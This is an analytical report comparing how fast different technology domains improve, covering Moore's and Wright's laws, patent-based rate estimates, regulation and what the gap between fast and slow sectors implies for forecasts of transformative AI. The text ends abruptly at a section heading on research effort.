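# Fast and slow domains of technology, and what the gap between them means for AI forecasts

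## What does it mean for a field of technology to speed up or slow down?

Technologies improve at very different speeds, and the gaps between them can last for decades. Electricity generation is one example. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a roughly 2,330-fold fall after inflation. The first commercial nuclear power plant also opened in 1956, and the cost of electricity from American nuclear plants doubled or tripled over the following decades. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation. Farmer and Lafond (2015) compare these histories in *How predictable is technological progress?*, but warn that a solar module is only one part of a working installation, and that the other parts have not become cheaper as quickly.

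There is a similar split in the wider economy. Computing, sensors and DNA sequencing have improved many times over within a working lifetime, while housing, construction and new medicines have barely fallen in price or have become more expensive. Some writers mainly blame regulation. Others point to the technologies themselves, since a programmer can test a change in minutes and a reactor designer may wait years. The two groups often misunderstand each other because "fast" and "slow" can refer to several different quantities.

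### Performance, cost, productivity and adoption

The usual unit of comparison is the technology domain. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) defines a domain as a set of inventions that serve one function using one body of knowledge. Magnetic data storage is one domain. Flash memory also stores data, but it relies on different physics, so it belongs to another domain. Housing and medicine are sectors rather than domains, and each uses hundreds of domains.

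A domain's performance is what its products can do, such as how many calculations a chip completes in a second. No single number describes it fully. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price. They settle for the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because most technologies share that measure.

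Cost can move differently from performance. In AI, *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of what a model can do) has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. However, much of the rise in the top scores came from running more expensive models. A user who wants the best available model may therefore pay more than last year, even though last year's capability now costs far less.

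Productivity describes the sector that uses a technology. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists usually measure technical progress with it. A hospital might buy a better scanner for less money and still treat the same number of patients with the same staff. In that case, the scanner domain has improved, but the hospital's measured productivity has barely changed.

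Adoption is the share of firms or workers that use a technology, regardless of how good it is. Video calls were good enough for many medical consultations years before 2020, but American medicine didn't take up remote consultations until the pandemic forced it to, and then only modestly.

### Improvement rates and doubling times

The improvement rate is the yearly percentage by which a technology's performance, or its performance per dollar, rises. The doubling time is the time the technology needs to double that performance at a given rate. If *g* is the improvement rate written as a decimal, then

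doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025. The natural logarithm of 1.49 is 0.399, that of 2 is 0.693, and dividing one by the other gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Ten years at that pace would multiply performance per dollar by about 54. A domain that improves by 3% a year needs more than 23 years to double, and gains only about a third in a decade. (Epoch AI weights each chip by what buyers spent on it, so the figure leans towards Nvidia's expensive hardware.)

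Two conversions between measures of improvement are easy to get wrong. First, a price can never fall by more than 100%, but an improvement rate has no ceiling. If a price drops by 90% in a year, performance per dollar rises tenfold, which is an improvement rate of 900%. The fall in AI prices that *The Price of Progress* describes means that performance per dollar doubles roughly every three and a half to five months. Second, many researchers fit a curve of the form *Q* = *Q*₀*e*^(*kt*) and report the exponent *k* as a percentage, which understates annual growth by a negligible amount for slow technologies but a huge amount for the fastest ones. Singh and colleagues do this, and their figure of 36.5% for integrated circuits means growth of about 44% a year.

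A technology that improves by the same percentage every year is improving exponentially, and each year's absolute gain is larger than the last. So in this report, a field speeds up only when its yearly percentage improvement rises, which shortens its doubling time.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a remark about manufacturing cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, up to the point where too many chips come out faulty. In 1965 the cheapest design had about 50 components. Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, expected that number to double every year, reaching 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He based the projection on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he cut the expected future pace to a doubling every two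 years, which is roughly the rate people now quote for the number of transistors on a chip.

Nothing in physics requires Moore's law to hold. According to the museum's account, the prediction partly fulfilled itself because chip makers treated it as a schedule they had to meet.

Researchers also use the name "Moore's law" more loosely, for any steady exponential improvement over time. In this general form, the cost *p* of a technology follows *p* = *p*₀*e*^(*μt*), where *μ* is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that this form of the law can be used to compare technologies without transistors.

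Wright's law relates cost to production experience rather than time. Unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed it in 1936 for the average cost of airplanes. In an example from the US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the curve has a 90% slope, so the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Wright's conjecture covered one model of airplane built in one plant, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out in a study of wartime production. Its application to whole industries across the world came later.

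The two laws look like rival theories, since one makes progress depend on time and the other on production. In practice they usually give the same forecast, and the reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose cumulative production *x* grows exponentially, so that *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*rt*). Solving for time gives *t* = ln(*x*/*x*₀)/*r*. Put that into the general form of Moore's law and the result is

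*p* = *p*₀(*x*/*x*₀)^(*μ*/*r*),

which is Wright's law with the exponent *μ*/*r*. Solar modules fit closely. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate a cost trend of −0.121 a year and a growth trend in cumulative production of 0.318. The ratio is −0.38, and their separate estimate of the Wright exponent is also −0.380. An exponent of that size means that cost falls by about 23% with each doubling of production. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the figure nearer 20%, from a different set of studies.

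Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies, making each forecast from earlier data only. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. They used whatever data they could find, though, and such collections probably overrepresent products that got cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and excluded 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement.

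Whether production itself causes costs to fall matters for regulation. If people learn to make things more cheaply by making them, then a rule that limits the number of reactors built also slows the learning, and the damage compounds. If costs fall with time regardless, the rule does little harm beyond the loss of those reactors. It is rarely possible to tell from the data which is true, because low prices also raise demand and so raise production. The Second World War comes close to a natural experiment, since armies ordered weapons because of the war and not because weapons had become cheap. Singh and colleagues report that accumulated experience and a separate time trend each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. There is also evidence that progress does not require exponentially growing effort. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues,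 2014) found that Moore's law still held in domains where the number of patents did not grow exponentially.

### Slow, decelerating and reversing

Writers on stagnation call fields "decelerating" when they may mean any of three conditions, and each condition needs its own explanation.

A field can improve slowly without slowing down. In Farmer and Lafond's data, American milk production improved by about 2% a year for almost eight decades, which implies a doubling time of around 35 years. By Singh and colleagues' estimates, most domains are like this and have never approached the pace of chips.

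A field truly decelerates when its rate of improvement falls while the technology keeps getting better. Chips are the best-known case, as their doubling time has grown from one year to two. The Belgian research centre imec adds in *Is Moore's law dead?* that the newest fabrication equipment is so expensive that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper. Chips still improve faster than nearly everything else, so a field can decelerate without being slow. Some researchers expect every technology to follow an S-shaped curve and flatten as it matures, and *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reviews such work. Singh and colleagues are sceptical. They argue that the flattening usually appears in one component or one company's products, and that the best performance in the whole domain keeps rising when another design takes over.

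Reversal, in which cost rises or performance falls, is stranger. It has happened in American nuclear power and in new medicines, where the number of approvals per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to about 2010 (Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards). Running out of ideas cannot by itself explain why a power plant becomes more expensive to build, because a builder with no new ideas could repeat the old design at the old price. There must be another cause, such as a change in wages, a loss of skills or a change in what society demands of the product. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money and has affected the historical prices of both coal and nuclear power, so part of a price rise may reflect a better product.

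Noise can easily be mistaken for any of these. Solar prices rose in the years before 2009, largely because materials became more expensive, and Nagy and colleagues reported that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. The experts were right, and by 2019 the price had fallen to about $0.38 per watt. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies fluctuate more around their trends than slow ones do, so a few bad years in a fast field are weak evidence of a slowdown.

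### Kinds of regulation

Rules can slow a technology at several points. Under prior approval, nobody may use a product, building or practice until an authority permits it. Medicines are the standard example, because a company must run clinical trials before it can sell a new drug. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado cites an increase in the cost of trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Not every cost in a regulated field comes from the regulator, and Dourado attributes most of this increase to dysfunction in the industry.

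Licensing laws allow only people with the right credential to do certain jobs, such as prescribing drugs or, in many places, wiring houses. Better tools can make these workers faster but can't legally replace them. Staffing rules have a similar effect. Dourado's example is the US government's resistance to cutting freight train crews by one person.

Land-use and siting rules determine what can be built where. Dourado considers land-use policy the biggest driver of housing costs in major cities, and describes years of delay and lawsuits for anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline or a transmission line. These rules also often require permission in advance, but the permission is for a particular site. A drug maker can sell millions of identical doses once a regulator approves the drug, whereas each new wind farm needs its own permit and its neighbours can sue.

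Under after-the-fact liability, a company can sell its product without permission, but courts make it pay if the product injures someone. The threat of liability can be expensive and can keep cautious firms out of a market, but it doesn't delay the first attempt. Much ordinary software is released on roughly these terms. Dourado's example of an open field is media, where American law requires no environmental review and the First Amendment keeps entry free.

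A field can have very different rules for research and for use. A chemist can make and screen thousands of candidate molecules under little more than laboratory safety rules, but then needs years of permissions before a patient may buy one of them. Most rules apply where the public might be harmed, and a molecule in a dish endangers few people. Clinical trials are research, but they are heavily regulated because they expose people to risk. Energy is similar. Dourado grants that digital tools have improved turbine design and drilling, but argues that the main obstacle is getting permission to build. In fields like these, research tools can improve rapidly for decades with little visible effect on the price of what the public buys.

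### Solow's remark and forecasts of AI

The economist Robert Solow famously described this kind of gap in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987 (the blog Standup Economist traced the quotation): "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth in American labour productivity fell from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

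Economists offered several explanations. One, reviewed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999), is that computers were a small share of the capital stock, so even spectacular progress in them could not move the total much. Another is bad measurement, since nobody has a good way to count the output of a bank or a law firm. A third is slow adoption. The historian Paul David compared computers with the electric dynamo, which was invented in 1866 but took decades to show up in productivity (Econlib, 2007). Solow later changed his mind, and told the *New York Times* in 2000 that computers had become visible in the figures. Dourado is unpersuaded, saying that the good decade from 1995 to 2005 arguably owed more to the opening of China's economy than to digital technology, and that growth since then has been dismal.

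Solow's remark is a concern for people who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Their forecasts rely on some of the fastest trends ever measured, in chips and in the price of running models, but most household spending goes to sectors with no such trend. Dourado examines housing, energy, transport and health, and finds that better software does not remove the main obstacle in any of them. He also observes that media, the industry most open to AI, makes up perhaps 2% of world output. If slow sectors like these act as weak links, necessary tasks whose slow improvement limits total output, then AI could become extremely capable without economic growth rising above its usual rate. How long that could last depends a good deal on why the slow sectors are slow. A legislature can in principle repeal a siting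 rule quickly, but it can't make concrete cure faster or shorten the years it takes to learn whether a drug extends life.

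## How far apart are the fastest and slowest technologies?

Magee and colleagues collected performance records for 28 technology domains. All of them improved roughly exponentially, at rates from about 3% a year for electric motors to 65% a year for optical telecommunications. These are continuous rates (the exponent *k* of the fitted curve), so 65% compounds to growth of about 92% a year. At these rates, motors take 22 years to double their power per kilogram, while optical cables take about 13 months to double the data they carry over a given distance for a dollar.

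### Direct measurements

*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) describes how the group builds such a record. The researchers choose a measure of performance that reflects what buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They then collect values from different years, plot the logarithm of performance against time and fit a straight line, whose slope is *k*.

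*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) released these records and added two more domains, permanent magnets and hybrid corn. The table below shows 12 of the 30 domains, with the last two columns calculated from *k*.

| Domain | Measure of performance | Continuous rate *k* | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
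| Optical telecommunications | data rate × distance, per dollar | 65.1% | 92% | 1.1 years |
| Wireless telecommunications | data rate | 50.4% | 66% | 1.4 years |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | resolution and speed, per dollar | 47.5% | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Computed tomography (CT) | resolution and speed | 36.7% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Integrated circuits | transistors per chip | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years |
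| Genome sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 29.3% | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Passenger aircraft | passenger-miles per hour | 12.2% | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 9.5% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 7.0% | 7% | 9.9 years |
| Combustion engines | power per kilogram | 5.7% | 6% | 12 years |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 3.1% | 3% | 22 years |
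| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 1.2% | 1% | 58 years |

At their respective rates of improvement, integrated circuits improve by a factor of about 38 over ten years, batteries by a factor of two, and motors by 36%. Hybrid corn improves by well under 3% a year, the rate researchers usually quote as the bottom of the range.

The figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The 30 records contain 398 observations, or about 13 each, and the MRI record has only six. *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics* (Benson, 2014) put battery improvement at about 3.4% a year, which is half the later figure and implies a doubling time of 20 years instead of 10. The rates also depend on what is measured. The battery record covers energy per kilogram, so it does not capture any fall in price.

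Selection is a bigger problem for comparing these domains with housing or nuclear power. The researchers looked for technologies with long published performance records, and estimated each rate from only the points that beat all earlier ones. A curve made of such points can't go down, so this method can't detect when a technology got worse. None of the 30 domains is a medicine, a building method or a nuclear reactor. The table therefore shows the spread among technologies that got better, and the spread across the whole economy must be wider.

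### Estimating rates from patents

The 30 domains cover less than 15% of US patents, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. Singh and colleagues tried to estimate rates for nearly all the rest, using 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015.

Singh and colleagues first sorted the patents into domains. Each American patent has both a US class and an international class, and they looked for overlaps between the two. The milling machine domain, for example, consists of the patents in both US class 409 and international class B23C. Using both systems helps because either one alone tends to group patents by function or by scientific principle, and a domain needs both. This gave them 1,757 domains.

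They then measured how central each domain's sources are. Patents cite earlier patents, so they form a network, and a patent is central if many chains of citations run through it. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, which would distort a raw count. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each patent's score with its scores in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the network, then ranking it against patents filed in the same year. A domain's score, *X*, is the average centrality of the patents that its patents cite. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means that the domain builds on inventions that much other work also depends on.

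The last step turns centrality into a rate, using a regression on the 30 domains with measured rates. Triulzi and Magee's published figures lie very close to the curve

*k* = *e*^(6.2*X* − 4.84).

Integrated circuits have an *X* of 0.648, so the curve gives them a rate of about 44% a year. The measured rate is 36%.

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, compared several predictors and chose the centrality of cited patents because it performed best. They tested the predictors by repeatedly fitting a regression to a random half of the domains and using it to predict the other half. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variance. The number of patents in a domain is a poor predictor of how fast the domain improves.

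Singh and colleagues' estimates of yearly improvement range from 1.9%, for mechanical skin treatments such as hair removal, to 228.8%, for client-server software that manages networks. They estimate that 82.7% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. The Washington think tank ITIF (2020) adds that more than 60% improve by less than 12.5%. Magee told MIT News that the domains improving faster than integrated circuits are mostly based on software and algorithms.

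The few very fast domains pull up the average, so a technology can be below average and still improve faster than most. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* column that makes robotics sound ordinary because it improves by 18.5% a year, slightly below the average of 19%. But if more than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, robotics is faster than most technologies.

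Because these rates are continuous, the doubling time is ln 2 / *k*, or 36.5 years for the slowest domain and 3.6 months for the fastest. Mistakenly treating the same percentages as ordinary yearly growth would give 36.8 years and 7 months. The error barely matters for the slowest domain, but for the fastest it reduces ten years of improvement from a factor of 8.6 billion to about 150,000.

### How far to trust the extremes

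A gain of 8.6 billion times in a decade is reason to doubt the top estimate, which also changed between versions of the study. MIT News reports that in the version published in 2021, the range is 2% to 216%, and the fastest domain is now systems for exchanging information across several channels. (ITIF's summary of the 2020 version gives the maximum as 288.8%, a misprint for 228.8%.) The slowest domain stayed the same, and more than 80% of domains were still below 25%. The finding that most technologies improve slowly is therefore much more reliable than any figure for the fastest one.

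The top estimates are extrapolations. The fastest rate in the regression's sample is 65%, and because the curve is exponential, raising *X* by 0.1 nearly doubles the estimated rate. If Singh and colleagues used about the same coefficients, their fastest domain has an *X* of around 0.91. The highest value in the sample is 0.78, for electronic computing, and the curve already overshoots badly there. It gives computing a rate of 102% a year, against a measured 33%. Computing is probably the closest thing to software in the sample, which is bad news for the software estimates. (The computing record counts calculations per second and ignores price, so the measured figure may be somewhat too low.)

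The curve also puts genome sequencing at 12% a year, when the measured rate is 29%. Its estimate is wrong by more than a factor of two in nine of the 30 domains, even though the regression was fitted to these same domains.

Direct measurements could settle the matter for software, but Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, made them for software or clinical medicine. The few that exist differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that programs for solving logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems had improved by 5–15% a year in recent competitions, a rate closer to that of batteries than of computer chips. *The Price of Progress* reported a fall in AI prices equivalent to a continuous rate of 160% to 230% a year, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of it. Rates near the top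 of Singh and colleagues' range seem possible for some software, but it would be a mistake to assume them for software in general.

Supply Side Liberal sensibly proposes testing the patent method by picking domains at random and studying their progress in detail. TechNext, the company the researchers founded to develop the method, instead advertises individual successes. For example, it says that a model from 2000 projected, about two decades in advance, that solar power would become cheaper than onshore wind. This is notable because the direct records show solar and wind improving at almost the same rate (9.5% and 9.2%), while the later patent estimates put solar far ahead (16.1% and 6.6%). But a company picks its best examples for its website, so customers can't judge from this one how often the method fails.

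The slowest measured domains give little support to the idea that regulation is what makes technologies improve slowly. They include electric motors, milling machines and hair-removal devices, and few people would call the last of these heavily regulated. MRI improved faster than computer chips even though American manufacturers need a regulator's permission to sell a scanner. These examples show that a technology can improve slowly for other reasons, but regulation could still contribute to high prices, since a siting rule can stop a building without making any crane worse.

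### Forecasting from past rates

Technologies are hard to forecast because they don't improve at a constant rate. Farmer and Lafond model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a technology that has a bad year doesn't tend to catch up with its old trend line.

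Farmer and Lafond tested their model by hindcasting, or forecasting later costs from earlier data only. Some technologies are much more erratic than others, but once they adjusted for this, the forecast errors for 53 technologies followed about the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be.

Lafond and colleagues give a formula for the simplest version of the model:

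expected squared error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from having misjudged the trend. Suppose the shocks are about 10% a year and the forecaster has five years of data. The typical error in a ten-year forecast is then 0.1 × √30, or 0.55 in logarithms, so about two thirds of the time the true cost will be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast. With 30 years of data the factor falls to about 1.4.

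Errors of this size would ruin many investment plans, but they are small compared with the differences between domains. Even if a forecast is off by a factor of 1.7, a 38-fold improvement is easy to tell from a twofold one. Past rates therefore predict fairly well which technologies will improve most over a decade, but they predict less well what any of them will cost.

These tests probably overstate the method's accuracy, though. Farmer and Lafond's sample left out stagnant technologies, so their results may not apply to them. When Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 products, they assumed that the forecaster knew future production, which no real forecaster does. Rates of improvement may also change over long periods. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* presents evidence that, over a long enough span, the performance of information technology has improved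 faster than exponentially, so its doubling times have shortened.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) calls Moore's and Wright's laws the two best statistical methods so far for forecasting average global costs from past data. It uses Moore's law for its main forecasts because Wright's law would also require a scenario for future production.

Forecasts of how widely a technology will spread can be much less precise. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) validated a forecasting method for technologies whose use follows an S-curve. Their median forecast is that solar panels will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, but the 90% interval runs from 18 to 290, a sixteenfold range.

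S-curves are harder still to use for AI capabilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and placed the inflection, the point of fastest absolute growth, in June 2025. The paper does not predict a plateau, but a curve of this shape levels off at twice its height at the inflection, which would leave room for only one more doubling after mid-2025.

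By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and task lengths of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR had switched to new, harder tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is far too large to be a single doubling. Until a technology clearly starts to level off, its record contains very little information about where the ceiling is.

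## Why do some technologies improve faster even without regulation?

Electric motors improve at a continuous rate of about 3% a year and integrated circuits at about 36%. Manufacturers can redesign either product largely without a regulator's permission, so something else must explain most of this twelvefold difference. Engineers and economists have proposed several causes, each of which can be roughly checked against the measured rates.

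### Parts that depend on each other

Changing one part of a machine often means changing others. A more powerful car engine may need a stronger gearbox, a larger radiator and heavier brakes, and the car may end up no better value than before. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) modelled this problem mathematically in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. In their model, a technology is a set of components, each with its own cost, and a change to any component affects *d* components, including that one. An inventor picks a component at random, draws new random costs for all *d* of them, and keeps the new design only if their combined cost is lower than before.

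Even when components don't interact, improvement gets harder as costs fall. Suppose a component's possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the current cost is *c*, a random attempt finds a lower one with probability *c*, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. The cost therefore falls at a rate proportional to *c*², and after *t* attempts it is about 1/*t*.

Interactions make this much worse, because several random costs have to be low at the same time. If a change affects *d* components with a combined cost of *C* (no greater than 1), the chance that their new costs add up to less is *C*^*d*/*d*!. Suppose each component has a maximum cost of 1 and has already fallen to 0.1. When a change affects only one component, one attempt in 10 succeeds. When it affects three, the new costs must add up to less than 0.3, and about one attempt in 220 succeeds. When it affects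 six, about one in 15,000 succeeds.

In the long run, the model gives

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(*γd*)),

where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. This is Wright's law if attempts grow in step with cumulative production. The table shows what the formula implies when *γ* is 1.

| Components that each change affects (*d*) | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed for a tenfold fall in cost |
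|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 10 billion times as many |

The figure in the row for three components is close to the 20% that researchers typically report for real technologies. The total number of components does not appear in the exponent. A chip with billions of transistors can therefore improve quickly, as long as engineers can change one part of the design without disturbing the rest.

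In real products, some components are more interconnected than others. An inventor can improve a component by redesigning it or by redesigning another component that affects it, so its long-run pace depends on which of these changes affects the fewest components. If even the easiest change affects many others, the component improves slowly. The slowest component eventually accounts for most of the cost and sets the pace for the whole technology. If only one component is this slow, the technology's cost barely changes for long periods and then drops sharply, but if several are, their drops average out and progress looks steady.

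McNerney and colleagues count attempts, but a forecast also needs to know how quickly attempts arrive. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, assume that inventors in every field draw on a single pool of ideas and combine existing ideas into new ones. If each idea takes part in one attempted pairing a year and a quarter of the attempts succeed, the pool grows at a continuous rate of about 12% a year. Scientific discoveries add fundamentally new ideas, without which inventors would eventually run out of combinations. A domain's improvement rate is then

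*k* = *A* × *K* / *d*,

where *K* is the growth rate of the pool and *A* is a scaling term, the percentage by which performance rises when engineers change a key dimension by 1%. With *K* at 12%, a domain with *A* = 1 and *d* = 4 improves by 3% a year, like electric motors. A domain with *A* = 3 and *d* = 1 improves by 36%, like chips. It is easy to pick values that fit two known rates, so this is no test of the model, but it does show that modest differences in design could produce the observed gap.

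Physics gives a reason to expect fewer interactions between parts in chips than in power equipment. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared devices that process information with devices that carry power. Chip designers mismatch the electrical impedance of neighbouring parts so that one part hardly affects the next. Designers of power equipment have to match impedances to transfer as much power as possible, so the parts affect one another more. High power also produces waste heat and other side effects, and limits on weight and space lead engineers to give one part several functions.

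By the same reasoning, software should improve quickly when programmers divide it into independent modules, and buildings should improve slowly because moving a wall can mean moving pipes, wiring and the beams above. The prediction for software is weaker than it looks because physics neither forces the parts of a program to interact nor keeps them apart, and in many old programs the parts depend heavily on one another.

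Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction on 27 domains. They counted six words or word roots that tend to signal interactions, such as "prevent", "overcome" and "undesir-", in about 100 highly cited patents from each domain. Domains with fewer of these words improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count. That accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. Aircraft patents had the most of these words and CT scanner patents the fewest, which fits the measured rates. But a CT scanner combines X-ray equipment, moving parts, detectors and software, and it's hard to believe that it has fewer interactions than a flywheel, which had one of the highest counts. The words are probably a crude measure, so the test gives the theory moderate support at best.

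Basnet and Magee conclude that technical fundamentals may largely determine how fast a technology improves, and that investment and talent may matter less. Their conclusion doesn't extend to regulation, because their model makes every new idea instantly available to everyone and leaves out regulatory delay. In McNerney and colleagues' model, inventors reject every change that raises costs, so the model can explain why a technology improves slowly but not why nuclear power or new medicines became more expensive.

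### Test cycles

A test cycle is the time needed to design a change, make it, try it and learn whether it worked. A programmer who tries a change every ten minutes can make about 12,000 trials in a working year. A chip designer who waits three months for each finished chip can make four. A builder might wait 18 months for one result, and a reactor designer might wait eight years. These are round numbers for illustration, and they assume a single team making one trial at a time.

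The consequences are large if progress depends on the number of attempts. With *γ* = 1 and *d* = 3, halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts. A team that has made four attempts would need another 28, which would take the programmer less than five hours, the chip designer seven years, the builder 42 years and the reactor team 224 years. (The formula describes the long run, so it is only a rough guide to the first few attempts.)

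Simulation can shorten the wait. Chip designers test most changes on a computer before they pay for a physical chip, so they learn from far more than four trials a year. Reactor designers use simulations too, but a simulation of the physics can't show how a construction crew will cope with the design or what will corrode after 30 years.

Some outcomes take a long time to observe, however fast engineers work. To learn whether a spacecraft will last 20 years, they may have to wait most of that time. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) found that the lifespan of spacecraft sent to other worlds doubled about every seven years over the whole space age, but only every 17 years for NASA missions since about 1990. Test cycles may partly explain this slowdown, because designers have to wait longer to learn about lifespan when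 spacecraft last longer.

The number of trials alone doesn't explain how fast a technology improves. American builders complete more than a million homes a year, yet housing is not one of the fastest-improving fields. A trial helps only if someone measures the result and other builders can copy it, and a small firm that finds a quicker way to frame a roof has little reason to measure the gain or tell its rivals. Fast trials are also not enough when better ideas are scarce. In software, for example, the logic-puzzle solvers that MIRI studied have very short test cycles but improved far more slowly than chips.

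### Smaller parts and larger machines

Some devices work better when engineers shrink them. Smaller transistors switch faster, and more of them fit into the same space. Basnet and Magee calculate that computations per second per unit of volume rise in proportion to 1/*s*³, where *s* is the length of a chip's features. Halving *s* therefore multiplies this measure by eight.

Many machines improve when they are made larger instead. A blast furnace's capacity depends on its volume (*s*³) and its cost mostly on its surface area (*s*²), so capacity per dollar rises only in proportion to *s*. Doubling the capacity should therefore raise the cost by 59%, and Basnet and Magee cite a 1974 study that found a rise of about 60%. In an engine, the heat produced depends on volume and the heat lost depends on surface area, so larger engines deliver more power for their size, but the advantage shrinks as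 they grow. Larger furnaces and engines also cost more to build and test, so pursuing these gains tends to lengthen the test cycle.

Rooms have to fit people, so builders cannot shrink a house the way chip makers shrink a transistor. Software has no physical size, so it benefits from shrinking mainly through the chips it runs on. Basnet and Magee suggest that the mathematics underlying algorithms plays the role of physics, but forecasters can calculate little from that idea.

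Scaling alone does not explain the measured differences. Basnet and Magee put *A* at least three times higher for chips than for combustion engines, but chips improve more than six times as fast. Fewer interactions would have to account for the remaining factor of two. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that comparing two domains is not a rigorous test, and say that a rigorous one would need reliable scaling figures for at least ten. Passenger aircraft are harder to explain because they improve about twice as fast as combustion engines, even though they can't shrink much and their patents had the most interaction words of any domain. However, the aircraft record measures passenger-miles per hour without dividing by cost or weight, so building a bigger plane counts as progress.

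### Factories, building sites and free copies

A factory makes the same product repeatedly, so when workers fix a fault, the fix carries over to every later unit. The ground, the weather and often the crew differ between building sites, so workers have to adapt each improvement before they can reuse it. Software improvements spread even more easily than factory ones, because copying a program costs almost nothing and every user can have the new version on the day its author releases it. Architectural drawings are just as cheap to copy, but workers still have to construct each building.

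In *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), Flyvbjerg argues that the projects that grow most successfully combine speed with modularity, the repetition of a standard unit many times. He calls slow, custom-built expansion "dumb" and says it is very common. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) compares 23 types of project and finds average cost overruns of 1% for solar farms and 233% for nuclear waste storage. These figures fit Flyvbjerg's argument, but they measure how well planners predicted costs, so they don't show whether costs fell over time.

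*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) places energy technologies on a scale from "granular" (small, cheap units that companies build in greater numbers) to "lumpy" (large, expensive units that companies build bigger). In an article on Bizcommunity, the researchers report that learning rates, the percentages in Wright's law, are twice as high for smaller-scale technologies, and say that small units give people more chances to experiment. They may be right, but solar panels also face much lighter safety rules than nuclear plants, so a comparison of small and large technologies is partly a comparison of regulations. IIASA's *Smaller scale solutions needed for rapid progress towards emissions targets* quotes Nuno Bento, one of the researchers, who warns that small units are "not a panacea". They also depend on large systems, and the article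 gives the examples of heat pumps, which need an electricity network, and insulation, which needs a building.

Mass production does not guarantee that a technology will improve quickly. Cheap copying spreads an improvement quickly once somebody has made it, but does not make the next one easier to find. Factories make electric motors in huge numbers, and seed companies can multiply a successful corn hybrid across millions of acres, yet motors and corn are two of the slowest-improving domains measured. Pills are also cheap to copy, but most of the expense of a new medicine comes before the first sale, in finding a molecule and running clinical trials.

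### Research effort

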